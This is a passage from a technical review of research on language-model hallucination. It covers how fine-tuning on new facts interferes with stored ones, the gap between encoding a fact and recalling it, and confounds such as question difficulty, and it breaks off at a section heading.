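The same mechanism can lead a model to guess when a name is familiar but the fact asked for is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and Claude declined instead when Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed them. Claude declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's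 co-authors.

A knowledge gap therefore leads to a fabricated answer only if the model guesses instead of declining. It guesses either because training has favoured guessing or because, as with Karpathy, it recognises the subject but fails to detect that the fact is missing.

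## Why do known facts go wrong after a model learns new ones?

In most fine-tuning experiments, the lost accuracy was on questions the base model could answer. A habit of guessing explains false answers about facts a model lacks, but a model that has the fact doesn't need to guess. Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for these losses.

According to the behavioural explanation, which extends Schulman's argument to known facts, a model that gets into the habit of answering without support also does so on questions it could have answered correctly. This should happen whatever the names in the new facts look like. According to the capacity explanation, the weights have limited room and new facts push out old ones, so the model should lose more old facts, of every kind, as it learns more new ones. According to the interference explanation, a model stores facts about similar names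 in overlapping ways, so learning one changes the others. It should then lose the most old facts when the new names resemble the old ones. All three explanations could be true at once.

### Old facts fail as the model learns new ones

Kaplan and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their questions covered four relations, such as which country a place is in and what language a work is in. They trained the models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts.

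In the smallest model, accuracy on these held-out known facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of them. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 95%. The two larger models ended at 85–86% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

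The smallest model lost more accuracy on facts it knew less firmly. After training on a mixture of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%, compared with about 60% after training on known facts alone. For WeaklyKnown facts, the mixture did less harm. It left accuracy at about 14%, down from about 16%, while training on known facts alone cut it to under 5%. Leaving out unknown facts therefore protects what a model knows well, but may make it lose some of what it barely knows.

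The known-only comparison does not control for how much training changes the weights. With 16 examples per update, each epoch has 1,000 updates on the mixed set and 500 on the known-only set, and the paper compares the runs by epoch with no stated correction. Accuracy stayed flat throughout the known-only run, so extra epochs would probably have changed little. But even an equal number of updates would not move the weights equally far, because training makes only tiny adjustments when a model already answers the training questions correctly. The experiments with invented names, described below, avoid this problem.

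### Preventing the loss

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many of the model's facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained some of these layers' weights and froze the rest.

| Weights trained in the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
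|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Output weights of the feed-forward layers | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Input weights of the feed-forward layers | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Whole feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All, without unknown facts in training | | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers still taught the model the question format, and it answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. It kept its old facts because it learned almost no new ones. (An appendix says that training the whole attention block does *not* prevent forgetting and that only training a single part of it does. The detailed results it refers to show that both work.)

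Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts at much less cost to the old ones. The team trained the model on known facts for one epoch and froze a copy of it. They then trained on the full mixture with a penalty for giving the possible next tokens different probabilities from those the copy gave:

total loss = ordinary training loss + *λ* × (difference from the copy's probabilities)

With *λ* = 1, held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as under ordinary training. Methods that limit changes to the weights instead of the outputs did much worse, leaving held-out accuracy at 80% to 83% at their best settings.

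The penalty seems to work by protecting the ranking of plausible answers. In a test with 10,000 invented places, applying it only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens kept the loss to about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10 points, the same as with no penalty.

The team also fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction data set. The highest accuracy that any run reached was 86.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below that peak, self-distillation 1.7 points below, and attention-only training 0.9 points below. The self-distilled model followed instructions about as well as the ordinarily fine-tuned one, and the attention-only model did slightly worse.

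The Alpaca result is weaker evidence than the controlled one. The test had only 229 questions, so 7.4 points is about 17 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning ended only 2.6 points below where it started. No run used the Alpaca data without the unknown facts, so ordinary overfitting could explain some of the late decline.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To separate the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries at random. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds of name were tested with the same questions, number of facts and training settings, and so with the same number of updates.

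The models learned all the new facts in every case. With a million places that had name-like labels, accuracy on held-out known facts fell by up to 39 points from its peak. When the places had random identifiers instead, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the countries with invented names or codes made little difference, so the drop depended on what the places were called rather than on the answers.

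The team then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the base model's hidden states for each kind of name resembled those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the states point in the same direction.

| Invented names (10,000 facts each) | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out known facts |
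|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple capacity limit does not easily explain these results, because a million facts need the same amount of room whether the places have names or codes. They also need little room for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such facts take less than 8 million bits. Capacity might still matter if the model has limited room to keep many similar names apart, but that is close to the interference explanation.

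The hidden states changed in the same pattern. During the first epoch, those for held-out places shifted by about 5%, whichever names the model was learning. The shift then grew to about 11% when the model learned name-like places, but stayed near 5% when it learned random identifiers or used self-distillation to learn name-like places.

### How learning one fact can change another

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simple associative memory, a table of numbers *W* that links subjects to answers. Each subject *x* has a vector *k*ₓ, called its key, and each answer *y* has a vector *u*ᵧ. The memory's score for an answer is

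score of *y* for *x* = *u*ᵧ · *W* *k*ₓ

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds to *W* the product

*η* (*u*_Greece − *ū*) *k*_Bergadenaᵀ

where *η* is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step therefore moves the memory towards Greece and away from what the model would have said. To find its effect on Milan, multiply the added term by Milan's key. The two keys combine into a single number, their overlap, so the score of any answer *y* for Milan changes by

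*η* × [*u*ᵧ · (*u*_Greece − *ū*)] × (*k*_Bergadena · *k*_Milan)

Only the overlap in this expression differs between old places. Suppose Milan's scores are 5 for Italy and 4 for Greece, and training raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 2. If the keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 1.4 to 5.4 and overtakes Italy's. With an overlap of 0.2, it rises only to 4.4, and the model still answers Italy. Even with an overlap of 0.7, the model would have kept the right answer if Italy had started more than 1.4 ahead, which fits the larger losses among MaybeKnown facts.

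Over many new facts, the pushes go towards different countries and partly cancel. What remains grows with the square root of

*S* = (number of new facts) × (average squared overlap)

so halving the overlap protects an old fact as much as training on a quarter as many new ones.

This explains the order of the four rows in the table, but the measured similarities don't fit the formula when the number of facts varies. For 10,000 name-like places, *S* is about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000. For a million random identifiers, it is about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000, so the identifiers should do far more damage, but they did less than half as much. Perhaps most of the 0.45 reflects something all inputs share that doesn't affect recall. Kaplan and colleagues offer the model only as a qualitative account. Its derivation assumes that keys stay fixed during training and that no two new facts share an answer,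 and neither assumption held in the experiments.

### Is learned guessing ruled out?

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the behavioural explanation can't easily account for these results, because the models saw just as many unknown facts whichever names they learned. This is evidence against a habit of answering that spreads equally to all questions, but it is harder to rule out one that spreads mainly to similar questions.

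The identifiers all begin with "Loc_" and look like database entries, so a model may treat questions about them as a separate format. It could learn to give unsupported answers for codes while still using its knowledge for cities. Models do process familiar and unfamiliar subjects differently. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found a known-entity feature that increases attention to the subject's name and an unknown-entity feature that reduces it. The graded series doesn't distinguish a learned habit from interference either, because a habit learned from place-like names should also carry over more strongly the more those names resemble real ones. Self-distillation penalises any change in the outputs, so it would suppress both.

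Like the PaLM experiment, these comparisons test only known facts and don't measure abstention. After learning a million codes, a model might still recall every old fact but be more likely to invent a county for Quillbrook. The experiments are therefore good evidence that interference damages known facts, but they provide little evidence about whether training on unknown facts makes a model more likely to guess.

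### Overconfident errors without fine-tuning

Interference may also contribute to errors about facts the model never had. *How do language models learn facts?* studies a small transformer trained from scratch on biographies of invented people, typically 64,000 of them, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each answer was, for example how many people came from Shanghai. Its performance then stayed level while it developed the attention patterns needed to look up a person by name. It learned facts about individuals only after that.

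The team also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. A model can do no better for these people than to assign each answer a probability equal to its overall frequency, and this one did roughly that during the level phase. Soon after it began to learn about individuals, it did worse, giving high probabilities to wrong answers about these unfamiliar people. It was still less confident about them than about people in the training data, so low confidence was some indication that an answer might be wrong.

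The model hadn't been fine-tuned, so a knowledge mismatch can't have caused this overconfidence. It could arise if an unfamiliar name activates what the model has stored about similar names. The paper suggests that storing more names in the same memory might make this worse, but doesn't test the idea.

When the team fine-tuned this model on new people, its knowledge of old facts collapsed within a few hundred steps, and adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing the old biographies back in reduced the final loss and helped restore damaged facts, but did not prevent the initial drop.

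Further training is not harmful in itself. When the team fine-tuned a model on people who had been in its pretraining data but whom it knew poorly, accuracy on this group rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, with no comparable collapse. Attention patterns stayed stable when the model learned new people, which suggests that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers. A tiny network with no attention, trained to link random keys to 30 possible answers, reproduced the main results, so interference in a simple memory is enough to produce the collapse.

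### The damage follows the wording

Dang and colleagues examined which questions models answer worse after learning new facts. Besides the direct questions about invented people described earlier, they wrote 12 reasoning tasks. One asks for the year of the tenth anniversary of someone's death, so the model has to state the year of death and add 10. As before, they trained the baseline model only on questions about known people. They then replaced the questions for one task at a time with the same number of questions about unknown people.

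After the model was trained on unknown people's anniversaries, its accuracy on anniversary questions about held-out known people fell from 67.7% to 9.1%. When asked directly when these people died, it was still right 66.9% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the baseline. It could evidently still produce the year of death, but no longer did so reliably on anniversary questions. This is difficult to explain if new facts simply overwrite old ones.

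The team then reworded each reasoning task. For example, a question about whether someone's birth year is odd became one about whether it is even, which changes the meaning but hardly any of the words. They measured how much training on unknown people in the original task lowered accuracy on each version, relative to the baseline.

| Wording compared with the training task | Meaning | Share of words in common | Relative loss of accuracy |
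|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

Shared wording mattered far more than shared meaning. This extends the idea of overlap from the names in a question to the rest of its text. The result is also consistent with a learned habit of answering that is tied to particular wording, so it doesn't show whether interference or learned answering is the cause.

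Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention. Models trained on unknown facts attended less to the person's name than models trained on known ones, and accuracy fell along with attention. Ghosal and colleagues had predicted such a shift from their account of shortcuts. A penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values reduced the loss of accuracy on questions about the affected attribute. But on a separate set of real-world questions, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to names fell further, so reduced attention to names can't fully explain the errors.

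*How do language models learn facts?* finds stable attention patterns, which seems to contradict the fall in attention to names that Dang and colleagues report, but the two studies make different comparisons. Dang and colleagues compare their models with one fine-tuned on known facts, and that fine-tuning itself increases attention to names. Part of the fall may therefore reflect the increase in the comparison model, not a decrease in theirs. The other study follows a single model over time and uses biographies instead of questions.

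The order of training matters too. A model trained on unknown facts first and a small set of known ones last did better than one that saw the same examples in random order. When known facts made up 20% of the data, the first model's accuracy on questions about invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The method still helped with an attribute missing from the known examples, so it doesn't work only by rehearsing similar facts.

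More updates can make the damage much worse. In a version of the experiment that used continued pretraining instead of fine-tuning, replacing known birth years with unknown ones lowered accuracy on held-out birth years from 65.5% to 56.0%. With smaller batches, and therefore more updates, the same replacement lowered it from 41.9% to 1.9%.

### Facts that come back

If a few known examples at the end of training can restore so much, the model can't have erased all the facts it stopped producing. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case where old facts returned without any such examples. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, so that, for example, no one in A shared a home town with anyone in B. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came only from B's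 list.

Recall of the facts about group A collapsed early, partly recovered as the model learned the new people, and then slowly declined. The model never saw group A again, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily.

The explanation again involves overlap between keys, which have a part in common because questions about an attribute look alike. If every new answer is on B's list, every update shifts this common part towards that list. The model then favours answers on B's list over those on A's, even though it still ranks A's answers correctly among themselves. Once the model has learned each new fact individually, the common shift no longer helps. It even interferes, because a normalisation step keeps the hidden state at a fixed size, so a larger common part leaves less room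 for what is specific to each fact. Training then partly reverses the shift, and the old answers return. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow, lasting decline. Subtracting the common shift from the model's output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B on 422 real facts that it knew. In one run they fine-tuned it on the randomly assigned employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages of invented people, and in another on the manufacturers of real products it didn't know. Recall of the old facts fell in both runs but recovered only in the first. They attribute the difference to hints in the product names. A car's name suggests a carmaker, so the common push keeps helping and training never reverses it. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and this test covers only one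 pretrained model.

Two kinds of forgetting could explain some of the disagreement about when the harm appears. In the experiment with Bergadena, the new answers were the same countries as the old ones, so a common push should largely cancel and leave the slow kind of loss. That fits a decline that tracks the learning of new facts. The explanation fits the early collapse in *How do language models learn facts?* less well, because the new people there came from the same generator as the old ones.

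The most direct evidence that OLMo still stored the old facts comes from editing its weights after fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix. This restored recall of most of the lost facts in both runs, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model worse at recalling the new facts. But once the model had learned some new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version had when it knew the same number of new ones, so the edit did more than undo part of the training.

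## How many wrong answers concern facts the model has stored?

Some wrong answers come from missing facts, and others from failures to retrieve facts the model has stored. OLMo still held most of the facts it stopped producing after fine-tuning, and probes sometimes pick out a right answer that a model never gives in a thousand attempts. More training text can supply a missing fact, but correcting a retrieval failure requires a better way to retrieve what is already stored.

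### Encoding and recall

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from the openings of Wikipedia pages, each linking two things named in the text. They first tested encoding, or whether the model's weights store the fact, with two tasks. In one, the model continues the page from just before the second name appears. In the other, it reads the same text and then answers a question about the fact. Developers usually include Wikipedia in pretraining, so the model was probably trained on nearly the same words. Four questions, two in each direction, then tested recall without the passage.

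The model responds to each task eight times, and its grade on a task *q* is

*g*(*q*) = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

which leaves out refusals and partly right answers. A model has encoded a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on *either* passage task. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on *all four* questions. The models do the passage tasks without thinking, which here means writing out intermediate steps before answering. They answer the four questions both with and without it.

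One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Suppose a model completes the passage with Paterson's name in seven of eight tries, which shows that it has encoded the fact. Without the passage, it names the bassist correctly six times with one phrasing of the question and five times with the other. When asked which band Paterson formed with the three others, it is right only three times with one phrasing and twice with the other, so the fact counts as encoded but not known. If thinking lifts all four grades above 0.5, the profile is "recall with thinking", and otherwise it is "recall failure". Different results would put the same fact in one of the other three profiles.

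| Profile | Passes either passage task | Passes all four questions without thinking | Passes all four with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The table below gives results for seven of the 13 models, as percentages of facts. It omits inference without encoding, which was 1% or less for all seven. The last column gives encoding failures as a share of the facts that stayed unknown even with thinking.

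| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Encoding failures out of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 42% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 66% |
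| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 87% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Recall failures rise from 13% of all facts in the smallest Gemma model to 32% in the largest, but the largest has also encoded more facts that it could fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, these failures fall from about 90% to 41%. Calderon and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they conclude from the Gemma models that greater size mainly improves storage and does not necessarily improve access.

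### Rare facts, reversed questions and thinking

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. The recall gap of 21 points is much wider than the encoding gap of 5 points, and the same pattern holds for all 13 models except the three smallest Gemma models.

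The percentage-point gap understates rarity's effect on encoding, though, because both encoding rates are close to 100%. Rare facts were 11 times as likely as popular ones to be missing from Gemini's weights (5.5% against 0.5%), but Gemini was only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall them once stored. Most of Gemini's errors on rare facts are still recall failures, because encoding failures are so few.

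The direction of a question also affects whether a model can recall the answer. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 83% of its encoded facts and both reversed ones for 74%. With four options to choose from, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones for any model, so the models could evidently recognise answers they couldn't produce.

Thinking let the Gemini and GPT-5 models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of those they had not encoded. It helped most where direct recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

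Thinking might help only by making the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. This seems to have happened in the Gemma models, which gave at least one right answer more often but became less consistent. In the Gemini and GPT-5 models, right answers became more consistent, which variety can't explain. The models might also have inferred the answers from other facts instead of retrieving them. Calderon and colleagues think retrieval is more likely, because each question needs only one fact and thinking rarely led to right answers about facts that a model hadn't encoded. But a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it, which weakens the second reason.

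### How much depends on the definitions

A model may pass the encoding test by guessing from the passage. The text about Love and Money names the three other founders and their instruments, which leaves only a bassist to fill in. Calderon and colleagues had a language model discard answers that looked guessable, and the smallest Gemma model passed the test for only 14% of facts, so most passages don't reveal the answer. But a stronger model also guesses better. Testing a model on pages about events after its training data ended would show how often it passes without having stored the facts.

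Passing "either task" is also much easier than passing "all four questions". Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task or question, and the results are independent. It would pass at least one of two tasks for 99% of facts but all four questions for only 66%, even though all are equally hard. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the actual distortion is smaller. Calderon and colleagues show that their conclusions hold under other cut-offs for the grade, but changing the cut-off does not remove this imbalance.

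The strict standard also counts a fact as unknown when a model answers the forward question, the one most users would ask, but fails the reversed one. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed all four questions for 65% of its encoded facts and the two forward questions for 83%. Dropping the reversed questions would halve the share of encoded facts that it can't recall directly, from 35% to 17%, but these would still outnumber the facts it hadn't encoded by more than three to one. With thinking, it passed the forward questions for about 95% of its encoded facts, so without the reversed questions, recall and encoding failures would be about equally common. The finding that GPT-5 mostly fails on facts it has stored therefore depends, with thinking, on the reversed questions.

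The choice of facts limits the result more, because even the least viewed pages are on Wikipedia, which developers favour and may repeat during training. If Quillbrook's county appeared only in a local newspaper, a model would be much less likely to have stored it. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other collections of text.

### Errors on questions a model can answer

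*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) uses a simpler method and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none were, and set aside the few questions in between. They then asked the models the known questions again with a different prompt.

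Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. With the new prompts, models gave wrong answers to 4–24% of known questions, depending on the model and the prompt. The rate was highest when the prompt included other questions with false answers. The wording may not explain all of the milder cases, because the first test gave three solved examples and most of the new prompts gave only one.

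Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected 9–51% of errors on known facts, but only about 1–3% of errors on missing ones. This supports the labels, though a model that has just answered a question correctly six times is likely to answer it correctly again after almost any change of prompt. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) checked the labels differently, by shifting the models' hidden states towards those that accompany right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of errors on known facts and 5–7% of errors on missing ones.

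*HACK* also used more natural prompts, such as a request for a clear and accurate answer, and the models then got 4–11% of the questions whose answers they had stored wrong. Llama had stored the answers to 66.0% of TriviaQA questions and lacked the answers to 30.6%. It got 5.2% of the stored ones wrong, which is 3.4% of all questions. If it also got every question in the 30.6% wrong, missing knowledge accounts for roughly 90% of its errors (30.6 out of 34.0). The same calculation gives 90–96% across the three models and two sets of questions.

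However, six failures are weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact. The model might have produced many of these answers if given the right passage. The models in *HACK* are also smaller than GPT-5, but size can't explain the whole difference, because the Gemma models that Calderon and colleagues tested, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, had shares of only 66% and 52%. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the different tests and questions.

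Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) investigated such failures in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by sampling 30 answers to each question. Sometimes a model gave the same wrong answer almost every time and the right one only occasionally. A probe trained to detect errors then chose among the 30 answers, and for some kinds of error this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points over the model's usual choice. The probe's success suggests that the hidden states often distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, even when it appears so rarely that it could be a lucky guess. The signal is specific to the type of task, as probes trained on one type rarely detected errors on another better than the model's output probabilities did.

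Checking for low confidence doesn't reliably catch these errors either. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), 10–40% of wrong answers to known questions had confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Having the facts and choosing wrongly

A model can also recall each relevant fact and still answer wrongly when it has to combine them. In the scientist tests from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a description fits two similar scientists until a final detail rules one out. A physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, for example, could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein, yet a model may answer Einstein because the theory is closely linked to his name. Two separate questions test whether the model can recall the facts behind the final detail. The table shows how models did on those questions when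 they had named the wrong scientist.

| Model | Wrong choices out of 2,925 | Both checks right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 73 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 300 | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 699 | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 182 | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 1,089 | 55% | 43% | 2% |

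Supplying both scientists' profiles nearly eliminated the errors, so the models could compare the candidates when given the facts. Missing knowledge still mattered, since GPT-5.2 with high thinking chose wrongly on 37% of questions when it had failed at least one of the two checks, compared with 6% when it had passed both.

The paper attributes the errors to strong associations from pretraining, but it didn't measure how often the training text contained them. Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so fame itself doesn't explain the errors. The paper's questions were also written to mislead models, so the results can't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

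Another of its tests requires no obscure facts. Models had to choose a sensible action in everyday situations. For example, when an inspector needs to test a trailer's brakes, the model had to choose between towing the trailer to the inspection pad and walking there without it. Models chose wrongly in 4–36% of 500 such cases, although the prompt stated the condition that determined the right choice.

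Medical studies often classify errors by what is wrong with the text, which gives less information about the cause. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians marked errors in models' answers about published case reports and recorded each error's type and risk to a patient. The models had to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. One answer described a patient's pulse as irregular, contradicting the supplied record, and a model can make that error without lacking any medical knowledge. The cause of a wrong diagnosis is harder to identify. A physician can see that the diagnosis doesn't follow from the record, but would have to question the model separately to learn whether it lacked a medical fact or failed to apply one.

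*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that 25 of 59 confirmed hallucinations were wrong numerical thresholds. A model might give a wrong threshold because it never learned the right one or because it confused two that it had learned, so this count also doesn't show how many errors concerned stored facts. Even finding the errors was difficult, since the automatic checker wrongly flagged 235 of the 606 statements it marked as possible hallucinations.

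### What is left for missing knowledge

| Study | Evidence that knowledge is missing | Models | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | Fails both passage tasks | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, with thinking | 13% and 25% |
| Calderon and colleagues | Fails both passage tasks | Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion parameters | 42–87% |
| Simhi and colleagues | No right answer in six attempts | Three models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 90–96% |
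| *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* | Fails both checks | Eight model settings | 0–5.5% |
| *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* | Fails at least one check | Eight model settings | 20–64% |

These figures count different things, so their average would not be meaningful. Calderon and colleagues count facts on which a model fails any of four questions, Simhi and colleagues count ordinary trivia questions, and the scientist tests count only choices between two deliberately similar people. The criterion also matters a great deal, since in the scientist tests the share for the same errors is at most 5.5% or at least 20%, depending on whether one failed check is enough to count a fact as not stored.

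Missing training data plausibly explains many errors by small models, and errors about facts that hardly anyone writes about. But for the strongest models tested and facts from Wikipedia, most failures on Calderon and colleagues' four questions concern facts the model has stored, so missing training data can't explain those failures.

Training data could still be indirectly responsible. A fact that appears in few documents, or always in similar wording, may be stored but hard to recall when the question is unfamiliar. The comparison of popular and rare pages fits this idea but can't confirm it, because page views only roughly track how often the training text mentions a fact. The experiments that deleted documents don't settle it either, because they measured only whether models still answered correctly. The deletions may have erased some facts and made others harder to recall.

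## Could question difficulty or model scale explain the link?

Obscure facts are rare in the training text, but they may also be hard to ask about and easy to confuse with better-known ones. Models might therefore get them wrong even if the shortage of text had no effect. Obscurity would then be a confound, a third factor that affects both how often a fact appears in the training text and how often models get it wrong. Comparisons between model sizes can mislead in a similar way, because larger models store more facts but also differ from smaller ones in their data and later training.

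### How a false link can arise

A model may get an obscure fact wrong because too few documents mention it for the model to learn it. Questions about obscure subjects may also be harder to answer because they are ambiguous, need awkward wording, or contain a name that also belongs to something famous. If question difficulty were the only cause, models would still make more errors on rare facts, but adding documents about those facts wouldn't help.

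*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports evidence that models confuse facts with better-known ones. In OLMo, the hallucination rate rose with the logarithm of the competing fact's relative popularity. Suppose the training text mentions ten times that Quillbrook is in Tamsin County. If another Quillbrook, in Jefferson County, is then added with a thousand mentions, the model may answer "Jefferson" even though the number of Tamsin mentions hasn't changed.

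Question difficulty can create a large false link between facts missing from the training text and wrong answers. Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard questions. The training text contained the fact for 800 of the easy questions and 200 of the hard ones. The model gets 10% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones wrong, whether or not the training text contained the fact. Its overall error rate is then 20% when the text contained the fact and 50% when it didn't, entirely because more of the questions in the second group are hard.

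| | Fact seen in training | Fact not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 80 wrong out of 800 (10%) | 20 wrong out of 200 (10%) |
| Hard questions | 120 wrong out of 200 (60%) | 480 wrong out of 800 (60%) |
| All questions | 200 wrong out of 1,000 (20%) | 500 wrong out of 1,000 (50%) |

Overall, the model gets 20% of the seen facts and 50% of the unseen facts wrong, even though seeing a fact did not change its chance of answering any question correctly. The gap arises because most of the seen facts belong to easy questions and most of the unseen facts belong to hard ones.

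### Comparing questions of equal difficulty

One remedy is to group the questions by difficulty and compare seen and unseen facts within each group. In the example, the gap then disappears.

Gekhman and colleagues similarly controlled for one source of difficulty, the type of question. Three of their 12 types ask which country something is in, which country something comes from, or what the capital of a place is. These account for 72% of the HighlyKnown facts but only 6% of the Unknown ones. The researchers gave every training set the same mix of types to keep this imbalance out of the comparison. Within each type, the Unknown facts may still concern more obscure subjects.

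Bands remove a false gap only if they measure difficulty well. Suppose the researchers in the example put each question in the right band 80% of the time. Among the questions they call easy, the model gets 13% of the seen facts wrong and 35% of the unseen ones. Among those they call hard, it gets 35% of the seen facts wrong and 57% of the unseen ones. Each band still mixes easy and hard questions, so 22 points of the original 30-point false gap remain.

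Controlling for question difficulty can also hide a real effect of rarity. If researchers rate a question as hard because most language models fail it, the rating partly reflects how rarely training data mentions the fact. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in five text collections. The rank correlations between collections were 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means the questions fall in the same order in both. A fact that is rare in one model's training text is therefore usually rare in another's, so comparing questions that other models fail equally often would largely mean comparing equally rare facts. Human ratings avoid this problem, but they depend on whether people answer from memory or, as in Kandpal and colleagues' check, with the relevant page in front of them.

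Studies that try to predict a model's errors from its hidden states have the same problem. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that a predictor can do well without learning anything about what the model knows. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, Llama 3 8B gets nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others, so a predictor can often tell from the topic alone whether the answer will be right. On questions with two options, a random guess is right half the time. Faulty answer keys also create patterns. If a benchmark lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" appears to hallucinate.

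Seo and colleagues estimate how much a predictor gains from information about the model by subtraction:

gain from the model's knowledge ≈ score with both kinds of information − score with question information alone

They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on the question. But the subtraction can understate the role of knowledge. If a model fails on a topic because its training data contains little about it, the topic predicts errors because it reflects that missing knowledge, yet the formula attributes all of this predictive power to the question.

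### Keeping the question and changing the model

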